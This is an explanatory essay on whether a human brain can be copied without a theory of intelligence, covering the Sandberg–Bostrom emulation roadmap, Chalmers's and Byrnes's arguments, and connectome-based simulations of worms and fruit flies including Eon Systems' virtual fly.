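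Hutter and Nielsen are partly answering different questions. Hutter gives a simple description of what an ideal agent would do with unlimited computation, while Nielsen wants principles that a brain or a real computer could use. In chess, for example, exhaustive search is easy to describe but impossible to run. AIXI may owe much of its simplicity to ignoring limits on computation. Hutter compares it to a gold standard that practical systems should aim for, and it can serve that purpose without being a design. Goertzel, who knew Hutter's work well and had spent decades on a theory of his own, wrote in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) that nobody had yet produced a theory that could guide the design of general AI as precisely as aerodynamics guides aircraft design.

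## The proposal to copy a human brain

Whole brain emulation, which many writers call uploading, is the proposal to copy the human brain, which already works, without first finding a theory of intelligence. Technicians would scan a particular person's brain in great detail, build a computer model of its parts and connections, and run the model. If the copy is close enough, it should behave as the person would, whether or not anyone can explain why. Yudkowsky put the idea fourth on his list of ways to avoid understanding intelligence, and it was one of the two that he granted would eventually work.

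### Porting a program

Hanson's comparison with porting has one condition: the programmers need not understand the program, but they must understand the language it is written in. For a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of its small parts. In outline, Hanson's argument runs:

1. A brain consists of small units, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Each has a limited range of internal states and a limited number of ways to affect its neighbours.
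2. Researchers learn to predict, well enough, how each kind of unit changes in response to the signals it receives.
3. They take a real brain apart and record every unit, its state and its connections.
4. A computer runs all the unit models together, connected as they were in the brain.
5. Because each part responds much as the original did, the whole gives the same sort of outputs for the same inputs.

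Nothing in these steps requires anyone to know what a memory is or how people form plans.

The argument depends on the second step, and Hanson gave two reasons to think good enough models of the units exist. Ordinary physics and chemistry act locally, which limits how complicated a small piece of tissue can be. Brains also tolerate small disturbances (a person with a slight fever can still do arithmetic), so small errors in the models should not ruin the copy. But he expected some errors to matter. A copy that got the effect of hormones on emotion wrong might go mad or attempt suicide, and so might an accurate copy with no senses and no way to act.

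Emulators for old games consoles show that a programmer can copy a system without understanding everything it does. A game is a long list of numbers, and the console's processor treats some of them as instructions. Suppose a simple console has three instructions: 1 means "store the next number", 2 means "add the next number to the stored one", and 3 means "show the stored number". A cartridge that contains 1, 5, 2, 3, 3 will make the console display an 8. To run it on a laptop, a programmer copies the five numbers and writes three short routines, one for each instruction. Those routines will also run every other cartridge for the console, including a chess program that plays better than the programmer.

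The comparison fails because the programmer has the console's manual, which lists every instruction and what it does, while nobody has such a manual for the brain. The programmer can also read the cartridge exactly and ignore most of the chip's physics, including its heat, because engineers designed the chip so that all that matters is whether a voltage is above or below a threshold. A neuroscientist has to find out which of a cell's many physical changes carry information and which can be ignored.

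Hobbyists have sometimes managed without a manual, working out what undocumented chips do by feeding them inputs and recording the outputs. But this is a kind of reverse engineering, though only of the parts, and an early console's processor had just a few dozen instructions.

### The 2008 roadmap

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, turned the idea into a three-stage research plan after a 2007 workshop with neuroscientists and engineers. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation reproduces some of a system's properties or outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal processes that cause them, down to a chosen level of detail. By this standard, IBM's cat-scale model was only a simulation.

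Scanning would probably destroy the brain. Technicians would preserve it chemically, cut it into thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. The thinnest branches of a neuron are about 50 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), so the workshop's participants thought the images would have to show details as small as 5 nanometres in slices 50 nanometres thick.

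Translation turns the images into a model. Software lines up the slices, traces every branch from slice to slice, finds the synapses and identifies the type of each cell. It also has to estimate each part's settings, such as the strength of a synapse.

In the simulation stage, a computer then runs the model, along with a simulated body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that several hundred trillion operations per second would be enough to render a world that convinces all the senses, a small fraction of what simulating the brain would need.

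That requirement depends on the level of detail. Their report lists eleven levels, and these six show the range:

| Level | What the computer keeps track of | Memory (terabytes) | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 4 | Spikes of each neuron, state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| 5 | Voltages and currents along each neuron's branches | 10,000 | 10<sup>22</sup> |
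| 6 | The same, plus concentrations of small molecules | 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 7 | The same, plus proteins and the activity of genes | 10<sup>7</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 10 | Every single molecule | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> |

(The inputs they give for level 4 actually multiply out to 10<sup>19</sup>, but a factor of ten hardly matters in a table like this.)

In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought a working emulation would need something between levels 4 and 6. Level 6 takes ten million times as much computing power as level 4. The supercomputer LineShine is just fast enough for level 4, about 4,500 times too slow for level 5 and 4.5 million times too slow for level 6.

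The table also shows how computing power can partly replace understanding. Physicists know the mechanics of molecules well, so a simulation at level 10 would need very little neuroscience, but no foreseeable computer could run it. At level 1, which is above the top row, each module of the brain becomes an ordinary program. A cheap machine might be able to run these programs, but somebody would first have to know what every module computes. The proposal relies on there being a level in between where the parts are simple enough to understand and few enough to simulate.

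Scanning is a more immediate obstacle than computing. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, for mapping a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons. Imaging would take twenty electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Paying people to correct the software's errors in tracing neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. A human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons, so at the same rate the twenty microscopes would need over five thousand years.

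### "Little need for whole-system understanding"

In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom answer Yudkowsky's complaint by arguing that an emulation needs a database of low-level facts about the brain and the rules by which its parts change from moment to moment. Why a piece of cortex is organised the way it is is a separate question. For example, the brain may use synchronised rhythms to bind an object's colour and shape together. If those rhythms arise from the properties of neurons, a correct model of the neurons will produce them, even if the experimenters don't know what the rhythms are for. Sandberg and Bostrom consider it entirely possible to know all the brain's parts and interactions without learning how they produce intelligence.

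A page later they qualify this: "Brain emulation cannot be achieved without some functional understanding." Researchers need theories to determine which data are relevant, and they need to know something about the brain's higher-level activity to check whether the model reproduces it. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the project to require a broad understanding of the brain's parts, but far less than a full account of how thought arises from them.

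One of the workshop's participants, the neuroscientist Randal Koene, later said the report did not deserve to be called a roadmap. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he objected that it concentrates on recording the brain's structure and does not explain how to find out what an unknown component does. Engineers call this system identification. They treat the component as a black box, record its inputs and outputs, and find a function that turns one into the other. Koene's example was Ted Berger's artificial hippocampus, a device meant to replace part of the brain's memory system. The device works with the timing and patterns of neural spikes, and Koene thought this level of detail might often be enough.

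Although his version of the plan still needs no theory of intelligence, it requires recordings from living tissue as well as images of dead tissue, and someone has to decide which signals matter.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers used emulation to argue that human-level AI is possible and will probably arrive. Chalmers's version has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
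3. If they emulate it, there will be AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average person.

He concludes that there will be AI before long, by which he means within centuries, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate effort prevents it.

Chalmers calls the brain a machine in the sense that it is a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, as every other organ appears to be. Some well-known critics of AI do not really deny this. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that the brain exploits quantum processes that no ordinary algorithm can reproduce, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that it does not work by manipulating symbols according to rules. Chalmers replies that both still describe a mechanism, so people could in principle build an artificial system that uses the same processes. A critic could reject the first premise only by holding that something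 non-mechanical affects the brain's behaviour. Chalmers sees little evidence for that, but does not consider the matter entirely settled.

He supports the second premise by arguing that a computer can simulate the physics of any machine to any desired accuracy. This supports the claim that emulation is possible in principle, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that it will happen "before long". Simulating every molecule in a brain would take more than a trillion trillion LineShines, so a practical emulation has to leave out most of the physics. Only neuroscience can show whether a brain can be emulated that way.

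The most famous objection is to the third premise. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who speaks no Chinese operating a system of water pipes and valves. Each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and the man follows instructions about which valves to turn. The system gives sensible answers in Chinese, but Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, a model can reproduce the pattern of a brain's signals without having the brain's power to produce a mind, just as a simulation of a fire doesn't burn anything.

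Chalmers disagrees. He thinks a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would also have the important inner aspects of a mind. But his argument does not depend on this, because he stipulates that intelligence is judged wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave. A machine that produces the outputs of a brilliant scientist will change the world whether or not it understands anything in Searle's sense.

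Setting Searle's objection aside is reasonable when the question is whether machines can outperform people, since the objection doesn't imply that the copy would do any task worse. But someone who hoped to survive as an upload would care a great deal about whether the copy was conscious.

### Deciding what to leave out

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that people can copy a brain without understanding how it works. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (Byrnes, 2023) describes two kinds of source code for an uploaded person. One is a very long list of numbered neurons, with the properties of each and the type of synapse that connects it to the next. The other resembles an unusually complicated machine learning program, with readable learning algorithms and sensibly named variables. In that case, a scan supplies the large tables of numbers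 that hold the person's memories, beliefs and desires.

Both routes begin with a connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and connections. Byrnes supports making one, but he expects only the second route to work. Even on that route, nobody could read the tables. The builders would understand how a brain learns, but not everything this particular brain had learned.

A copy of a brain can omit fine details only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that its large-scale behaviour does not depend on the details below some level. A laser has this property, since physicists can predict its beam without following each atom, but turbulent water does not, because tiny swirls grow into large ones. If the brain is like turbulent water at every level of detail a computer could handle, emulation will fail.

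Hanson gave a reason for optimism in his later book *The Age of Em*, which Byrnes quotes. Evolution shaped the brain to process signals reliably, so the physical quantities that carry signals should be largely insulated from everything else that happens in a cell. Artificial ears and eyes already work because engineers could identify the relevant signals in those organs. He thought people would need at most a thousand years to understand how brain cells handle signals.

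Byrnes replies that some signals are easy to miss. If you eat something unfamiliar and feel sick a few hours later, you may come to dislike the food, but not if the sickness follows within minutes or after several days. Researchers found a likely mechanism in neurons of the insular cortex, where a new taste sets off two molecular changes. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste, and one lasts until about three hours after it and the other until about eight. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would see it respond differently to identical inputs for no apparent reason.

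The loss of food aversions would matter little in an upload, but Byrnes worries that ordinary thinking may rely on similar slow changes, for instance when an idea comes back more easily because you were considering it that morning. Cells can also store information by changing which of their genes are active. Byrnes believes that human learning mostly happens in and around synapses, but doubts that a copy could leave out the rest and still behave correctly.

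These cases are consistent with Hanson's claim that the signals are separable from the background, since a slow chemical change can be separable too. But they make it unlikely that recording just the wiring and the spikes would be enough to copy a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom propose a sensible test, which is to model a small circuit at several levels of detail and see how much detail one can remove before the circuit's behaviour changes.

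### Modelling each kind of part

Porting looks attractive if the brain has a few types of component arranged in countless different circuits, because a researcher could then study only the components. Byrnes suspects that the components are almost as varied as the circuits. In the thalamus, for example, some synapses join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends signals out through a dendrite, which normally receives them.

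Many synapses also use metabotropic receptors, which are hard to characterise. Simpler receptors let charged atoms into the cell at once, a process that a few equations can describe. Metabotropic receptors start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell. Depending on the cell, this may change how its synapses learn, which genes are active or what chemicals it releases, and the effect may last for seconds or days. Researchers would have to work out these chains for every type of neuron that has such receptors. Sandberg and Bostrom mention that there may be as many as 10,000 types of neuron.

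By comparison, Byrnes thinks the brain can have at most a few thousand distinct functional circuits to reverse-engineer, because only about 20,000 genes specify the brain and the rest of the body. But the same genes also specify the brain's components, so the limit should apply to them too. His argument doesn't show that the circuits are easier to understand, and it suggests that studying the components may be as much work as studying the circuits.

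### Settings that a scan does not show

Even a perfect model of each type of neuron needs parameter values for each individual neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom call estimating these values from images the "hardest and currently least understood issue".

An electron microscope gives some clues about what a synapse does. Between 75% and 95% of synapses in the cortex have a thick, dense patch on the receiving side. Most of these excite the next neuron, while most of the others inhibit it. But some synapses are "silent", meaning they lack the working receptors needed to pass on an ordinary signal, and these look the same as active ones under the microscope.

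A single mistake of this kind can change what a neuron does. Suppose a neuron fires when its inputs add up to at least 10, and a scan shows two similar synapses on it that each appear to contribute 6. The model neuron will fire whenever both inputs arrive together. But if one synapse is actually silent, the total never exceeds 6 and the real neuron never fires.

In experiments that fitted detailed models to recordings from neurons, different combinations of settings could reproduce the same activity. This suggests that copying a brain need not require finding the original settings. But the successful combinations lay in narrow, separate regions, so a rough guess that fell between two regions would probably fail.

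Additional staining could reveal some of the missing molecules, and recordings from the living brain could help to determine the other settings, but neither is available yet on the necessary scale. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, most existing connectomes contain little molecular information. No method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

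### When the copy does not work

A first attempt to copy a brain would almost certainly fail, and someone would have to find out why. Byrnes's best example of how hard this can be is the release of the hormone oxytocin during suckling. Every few minutes, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together in a burst and release a pulse of oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. One line of code could describe that behaviour, but the neuroscientist Gareth Leng and others took decades to build a model that produced it from the properties of the cells.

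Neither synapses nor direct electrical links could account for the synchrony. The cells turned out to release oxytocin and another chemical from their dendrites, and both chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue. Leng's colleagues could easily reach the cells, and they knew exactly what a correct model should do. People who copied a whole brain without understanding it would face a great many such circuits and would not know what most of them were supposed to do. If the copy had something like an epileptic seizure, its builders would have to look for the fault among 10<sup>15</sup> synapses.

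Another of Byrnes's examples is less convincing. Biologists know the complete wiring of about thirty neurons that control part of a lobster's stomach, but after decades of study they still cannot fully explain how the circuit works. Byrnes takes this as evidence that building working models from the bottom up is hard. It is at least as strong evidence against his own plan, which requires people to explain the circuits of an entire human brain.

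He also mentions the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, though nobody has built a model of them that reproduces all of the worm's behaviour. He adds that David Dalrymple, who worked on that problem, remains hopeful about human uploads. Koene considered the worm a poor test and preferred the fruit fly, because the worm's neurons are so specialised that copying them is more like copying 302 different brain regions.

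One reader of Byrnes's essay objected to reverse engineering, arguing that understanding each piece is enough and that a version rebuilt from high-level principles could leave out something important that nobody had noticed. The risk is real, because a redesigned brain contains only what its designers thought to put in. A bottom-up copy can include mechanisms its makers know nothing about, as long as their models of the parts are accurate.

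The two methods could support each other, and in practice they probably would have to. Sandberg and Bostrom propose testing the tracing software on artificial tissue whose wiring researchers already know. They also suggest training an animal such as a snail before scanning it, then checking whether the copy remembers what the snail learned. Researchers could run this second test without knowing how snails store memories, but to repair a copy that failed it, they would need at least a rough idea of where the fault might be.

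The porting argument therefore holds in a weaker form. People copying a brain may not need a theory of intelligence, but they do need to understand thousands of kinds of parts and know enough about what the larger circuits do to recognise a fault. Computing power would help researchers test more guesses about missing settings, but it would not help them notice that they had forgotten to measure something.

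### Training a model on brain recordings

Another reader of the essay proposed copying the brain's behavior without modeling its cells. People would record what goes into the brain and what comes out, then train an artificial neural network to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. The reader imagined a laboratory with cameras and sensors on the walls and on the mice. One network would learn to move a simulated mouse as the real ones move. A second would learn to predict the first network's settings from brain scans, so that a new scan could produce a new digital mouse. The method does not strictly require neuroscience, although the reader thought neuroscience would help people choose a good structure for the network.

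In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the result would be a simulation, because the network could produce the right behaviour through a different process. Max Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, says in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that emulation means replicating "the very architecture that gave rise to the behavior". The difference would show up in unfamiliar situations. Another reader pointed out that a language model trained on everything a person had ever said might imitate them for a good while without thinking as they do.

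Several groups now train large networks on recordings of brain activity. The most ambitious academic effort is the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which Stanford University announced on 2 November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team hopes to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. Private donors are funding the project, but Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

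The project uses two types of scanner because neither is good enough alone. A very powerful MRI machine tracks blood flow and oxygen and can locate activity to within about a millimetre, but its timing is poor. A wearable helmet measures the tiny magnetic fields from neurons' currents and can follow changes from one millisecond to the next, but it locates their source much less precisely. In the first of ten planned experiments, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced, with one scanner and then the other.

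A network will then learn to predict the recordings. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) presents the "super-resolution" hypothesis that a single model that has to match the detailed images, the precise timing and the person's behaviour at once will capture brain activity more finely than either scanner can. It might even rival recordings from electrodes inside the brain.

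This is possible in principle, since two blurred pictures taken from different angles can contain more information than one. But a cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, and a vast number of firing patterns would look the same on both scanners. The data alone cannot show which one occurred, so the finer details the network predicts would depend partly on its own structure. The team plans to test the model on conditions it has not seen, on other groups' data and against simpler models. To check the super-resolution claim itself, someone would have to compare the predictions with recordings from inside the brain.

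The project has no results yet. *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) reported on 11 November that the team was still waiting for ethical approval to recruit participants. Unlike people who want to upload a brain, the researchers want to predict how a brain will respond to a stimulus or a treatment. This could help them work out, for example, where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one. The model might make these predictions very well and still be unable to hold a conversation.

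Meta has also released a model of this type, which Meta AI's *Introducing TRIBE v2* presented in March 2026. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes an exchange between neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault over whether a network that predicts brain activity can also help explain it, and whether an explanation would have to include the body.

If a network predicted a brain perfectly, researchers would at first understand neither the network nor the brain, but the network would be much easier to study. They could switch off any part of it and repeat the same moment a thousand times to see what changed, which they cannot do with a person.

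### Could a copy become more intelligent than people?

Even a perfect copy of a person would only be as intelligent as that person. Chalmers therefore asks whether a way of creating intelligence is extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Learning methods are probably extendible, because someone can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it would not produce more intelligent children. Emulation has a similar limit, because improving an already accurate copy only makes it more like the original.

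Faster hardware would make a copy more productive. At a hundred times normal speed, a copied mathematician could do a century of work in a year, and Hanson expected people to make many copies of the best workers. A large team of fast copies might well outperform any ordinary person or group on tasks that reward time and effort. By Chalmers's definition, the copies would be no more intelligent than the original, and would presumably still fail at a problem the original could not solve in a thousand years. Hanson warned that a copy might go mad or gradually lose the ability to learn after a few hundred years of experience.

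Going further would mean changing the copy, which is hard to do without understanding it. Byrnes imagines an upload as a file that runs perfectly but that nobody can interpret, so random changes would mostly just break it. If the learning algorithms were readable, people could try giving the cortex ten times as many neurons, or replace the person's natural drives with a drive to raise a company's share price. Byrnes worries about AI that humans cannot control, so he would prefer the unreadable file because it is harder to modify, but he doesn't believe that anyone can make one.

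Chalmers did not think the limit would last long. Fast copies of good researchers could work on other methods of creating AI, and experiments on emulated brains could teach people how to improve them. On this view, people could copy a brain first and learn how it works afterwards, but they would need at least some of that knowledge, or a different method, to build anything smarter.

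## Fruit flies simulated from their wiring diagrams

Copying a brain from its wiring requires a map of its connections. Nobody has a complete map for a person or even a mouse, but researchers have them for a small worm's nervous system and for fruit flies' brains. Models built from these maps test the porting argument better than the cat-scale cortex did, because their builders did not have to invent the connections.

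### The worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of its nervous system after 15 years of work. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says the team's computer, with 64 kilobytes of memory, was too weak for the job, so they traced the neurons by hand through printed micrographs with coloured pens. The map shows about 5,000 synapses between neurons, 2,000 junctions with muscles and 600 gap junctions, which let current pass directly from one cell to another.

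A home computer can easily simulate a network of this size, so computing power does not limit the models. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that crawls, but in the version its members described in 2018, signals went only from the neurons to the body. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm sends signals both ways. It has 136 of the worm's neurons and a soft body with 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards an attractive chemical. Its builders checked their neuron models against electrical recordings for only five cells and inferred the rest from similar cells. They then adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, so the wiring diagram alone did not produce the crawling.

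The wiring diagram leaves out much of how neurons signal to each other. In one set of experiments, researchers switched on neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that the diagram did not predict. One reason is that neurons also release neuropeptides, small molecules that can reach cells that the releasing neuron has no synapse with. The worm makes more than 300 kinds, and no simulation includes them.

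As many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can also differ between worms of the same age and sex, and White's map combined pieces of several worms. Nobody knows yet how much this matters for a simulation.

Training a network on recordings instead of wiring has not solved the problem either. Networks trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict neural activity about 20 steps ahead, or roughly 14 seconds. The 2025 report estimates that predicting 180 steps ahead, or about two minutes, would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

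### One equation for every neuron

A fruit fly's brain is several hundred times larger than the worm's nervous system, and flies can learn, court and fight. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of one female's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting its errors.

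Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a slightly earlier version of this map, with 127,400 neurons, into a working model. They used the same simple description for every neuron, known as leaky integrate-and-fire:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V<sub>rest</sub>)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

- v is the neuron's voltage, and V<sub>rest</sub> is the value it returns to without input, −52 millivolts.
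- g is the input now acting on the neuron. When another neuron spikes, g jumps by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two, upwards if the sender excites and downwards if it inhibits.
- T is 20 milliseconds and sets how slowly the voltage follows the input. τ is 5 milliseconds and sets how quickly the input fades.

If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes, drops back to −52 and cannot spike again for 2.2 milliseconds.

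Suppose a neuron receives one spike through 100 excitatory synapses. The input jumps by 27.5 millivolts but fades before the voltage can catch up, so the voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts, short of the 7 needed to fire. If a second neuron with 100 excitatory synapses spikes at the same moment, the rise doubles to 8.7 millivolts and the receiving neuron fires. If the second neuron is inhibitory instead, the two inputs cancel and the receiving neuron doesn't fire.

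Whether each connection excites or inhibits therefore matters a great deal, but a wiring diagram does not show it directly. Software predicted from the images which transmitter, or signalling chemical, each synapse releases, and Shiu and colleagues used those predictions to label each neuron as either excitatory or inhibitory. They counted acetylcholine as excitatory and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. Glutamate can do either in flies, and about 24% of the neurons use it. When they treated it as excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model. Their good reasons for choosing inhibition came from earlier experiments on flies rather than from the map.

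They took almost all the other numbers from earlier work too. They tuned only the 0.275 millivolts per synapse, setting it so that a strong sugar signal made a feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. Raising or lowering it by 30% made the model's predictions only slightly less accurate, which is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to copy a brain without measuring every setting exactly.

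Simulating one second took about five minutes on a single processor thread, a tiny fraction of the computing used for the cat-scale cortex, which ran on supercomputers. Predictions from the fly model have also been tested.

### What the wiring predicted about feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. Biologists already knew which neurons detect sugar and which motor neuron, MN9, lifts the proboscis. Shiu and colleagues made the model's sugar neurons fire 100 times a second, and activity spread through the network to MN9 every time. They then repeated the test on 100 versions of the model with randomly shuffled connection strengths. MN9 responded strongly in only one of them, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

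For a broader test, they took 106 types of neuron from the feeding region and predicted which would move the proboscis if something switched them on. They checked the predictions in live flies, using genetic engineering to make each type of neuron respond to red light:

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

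The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but most of the types do not move the proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. More impressively, it found 10 of the 14 types that do, with one false alarm. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, it was right 91% of the time, or 84% excluding this screen's results.

Some predictions were new to biologists. One group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, responds to low salt, and researchers had suggested that these neurons attract flies to it. The model predicted that they would suppress feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from eating very concentrated sugar. Experiments on live flies confirmed both predictions.

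The researchers also tried the model on an unrelated behaviour, in which flies brush their antennae when something touches them. Two groups of touch neurons can each trigger this, and both connect directly to a neuron called aBN1, the first with 103 synapses and the second with 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate aBN1, and recordings from flies confirmed this, though anyone reading the diagram would expect both groups to activate it. In the model, the second group also activates three inhibitory neurons, which could explain the difference, but nobody had tested this.

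Some of the model's predictions were wrong. Activating a neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but it had no effect in the model. Phantom is inhibitory, and it probably works by silencing another inhibitory neuron that normally inhibits the feeding circuit. Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so Phantom had nothing to silence. The model was also wrong about a neuron called Usnea, which seems to rely on neuropeptides.

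The porting argument worked fairly well for these two reflexes. Nobody programmed the feeding circuit, and a crude model of the parts with the right connections reproduced much of it. But the researchers had to know where the signals go in and where they come out. Without decades of work on taste neurons and MN9, they would have had no way to tell what any of the network's activity was for.

### A visual system that also needed a task

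Many neurons in the fly's visual system do not spike, and detecting motion depends on timing, which the wiring does not specify. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues therefore combined the wiring with training in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024). Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The wiring determined which neurons connect and by how many synapses. Training had to find the remaining 734 numbers: how fast each type of neuron responds, its resting voltage, and how strong one synapse is for each kind of connection. Without the wiring, training would have had to find more than a million numbers.

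They set these numbers by gradient descent, as AlphaZero's designers did for its network. They trained the model on clips from the animated film *Sintel* to estimate which way each part of the picture was moving, without using any recordings from real flies. They then compared the model's neurons with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

Biologists knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more strongly to light or to dark, and the ten best versions of the model, taken together, predicted all 32 correctly. These versions also correctly identified the T4 and T5 cells as the neurons that detect motion.

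The researchers tested the model without the training and then without the detailed wiring, and found that it needed both to predict light and dark preferences and the direction of motion well. With the correct wiring but random settings, it still predicted light and dark preferences well but did badly on the direction of motion. When they trained it on the task but gave it only the types of cell that connect, not the detailed connections, its predictions were poor.

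Even the wiring and the task together did not always determine how a cell would behave. The researchers trained 50 versions with the same wiring on the same task. In some, one kind of T4 cell detected upward motion, as it does in real flies. In others it detected downward motion, and in a third group it had no preference. The upward group did best on the task, but only narrowly, with an average error of 5.30 compared with 5.32 for the downward group. Someone who judged the models only by how well they detected motion could easily have picked one that worked differently from a fly. A single measurement from a living T4 cell was enough to rule out the wrong versions, and it also led to correct predictions for two other types of cell.

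Lappalainen and colleagues think the method works partly because each neuron in the circuit connects to few others, which leaves fewer ways to do the task. They tested this with artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. When they knew only which units were connected, the correlation between activity in the copies and in the originals was 0.85 if 10% of possible connections existed, and 0.38 if 80% did.

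### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video shows a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off its antennae, walking on and starting to eat. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team joined Shiu's brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. The two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds:

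1. The program works out what the fly is touching or tasting and activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads.
3. The program reads a few output neurons and turns their firing into simple commands, such as "turn left" or "groom".
4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

More than a thousand neurons carry signals down from a fly's brain to its body, but the demonstration uses only a handful. DNa01 and DNa02 steer, oDN1 sets the walking speed, another type starts grooming, and MN9 starts feeding. These neurons act on separate controllers, which had learned to imitate the movements of real flies, rather than moving the legs directly.

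The parts have quite different origins:

| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and by how many synapses | The wiring diagram |
| Whether each neuron excites or inhibits | Software's guess from images, plus biologists' knowledge of transmitters |
| How a neuron responds to input | A standard equation and earlier measurements |
| Which neurons detect sugar or dust | Earlier experiments |
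| How strongly sugar or dust activates them | The team's choice |
| Which neurons control turning, speed, grooming and feeding | Earlier experiments |
| How much their firing changes the movement | The team's choice |
| How the legs move in walking | Controllers trained to imitate flies |
| The shape of the body | An X-ray scan of a fly |
| Vision | Lappalainen's model, so wiring plus training |

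The visual system has little effect on the simulated fly's behaviour, and Eon Systems calls it "decorative" for now. The simulated fly does not learn and has no hormones and almost no internal states. A real fly that is full ignores sugar it would have gone for an hour earlier, but this one would react the same way each time. The company acknowledges these limits and writes that the work does not prove that structure alone can reproduce a fly's full range of behaviour.

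Whether sugar on a leg leads to feeding depends on the wiring of the brain model, and Shiu's shuffling test suggests that it almost never would if the wiring were scrambled. But the walking, which is the most lifelike thing in the video, comes from the trained controllers. A short handwritten program that ate on contact with sugar, groomed when dusty and otherwise turned towards the food could probably steer the same controllers through a similar scene. The video therefore cannot show how good the copied brain is.

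Eon compares its output neurons to the controls of a car. If you know the positions of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, you can predict a lot about where the car will go without simulating the engine. This is a fair defence of the shortcut for predicting where the fly goes, but an emulation is also supposed to reproduce the mechanism that moves it.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a group at the University of Washington posted *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), which illustrates this problem. The group connected the worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body and trained the combined model to walk. eLife published the paper with reviews in August.

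They modelled the worm's 302 neurons with connection strengths based on the number of synapses, and did not train any of them. The fly's body has 148 sensors for the positions and movements of its parts. The researchers connected these at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a neuron normally detects touch, chemicals or anything else. An artificial neural network read the worm's motor neurons and controlled the 42 simulated motors in the fly's six legs. They trained only this network, using reinforcement learning with rewards for matching the leg movements of real flies.

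The fly walked very realistically, with its joints bending much as they should and its legs properly coordinated. Worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues call their own model scientifically meaningless and write that "behavioral fidelity is achievable without biological fidelity".

It works because walking is repetitive. As the legs swing, their sensors send rhythmic signals into the worm's network, which turns them into many signals with the same rhythm but different timing. A trained network can learn to combine these into the path of each joint. The worm's brain supplies varied signals, and its particular connections may hardly matter. Researchers at Janelia, the Virginia research campus, had already trained ordinary neural networks to make a simulated fly walk and fly realistically.

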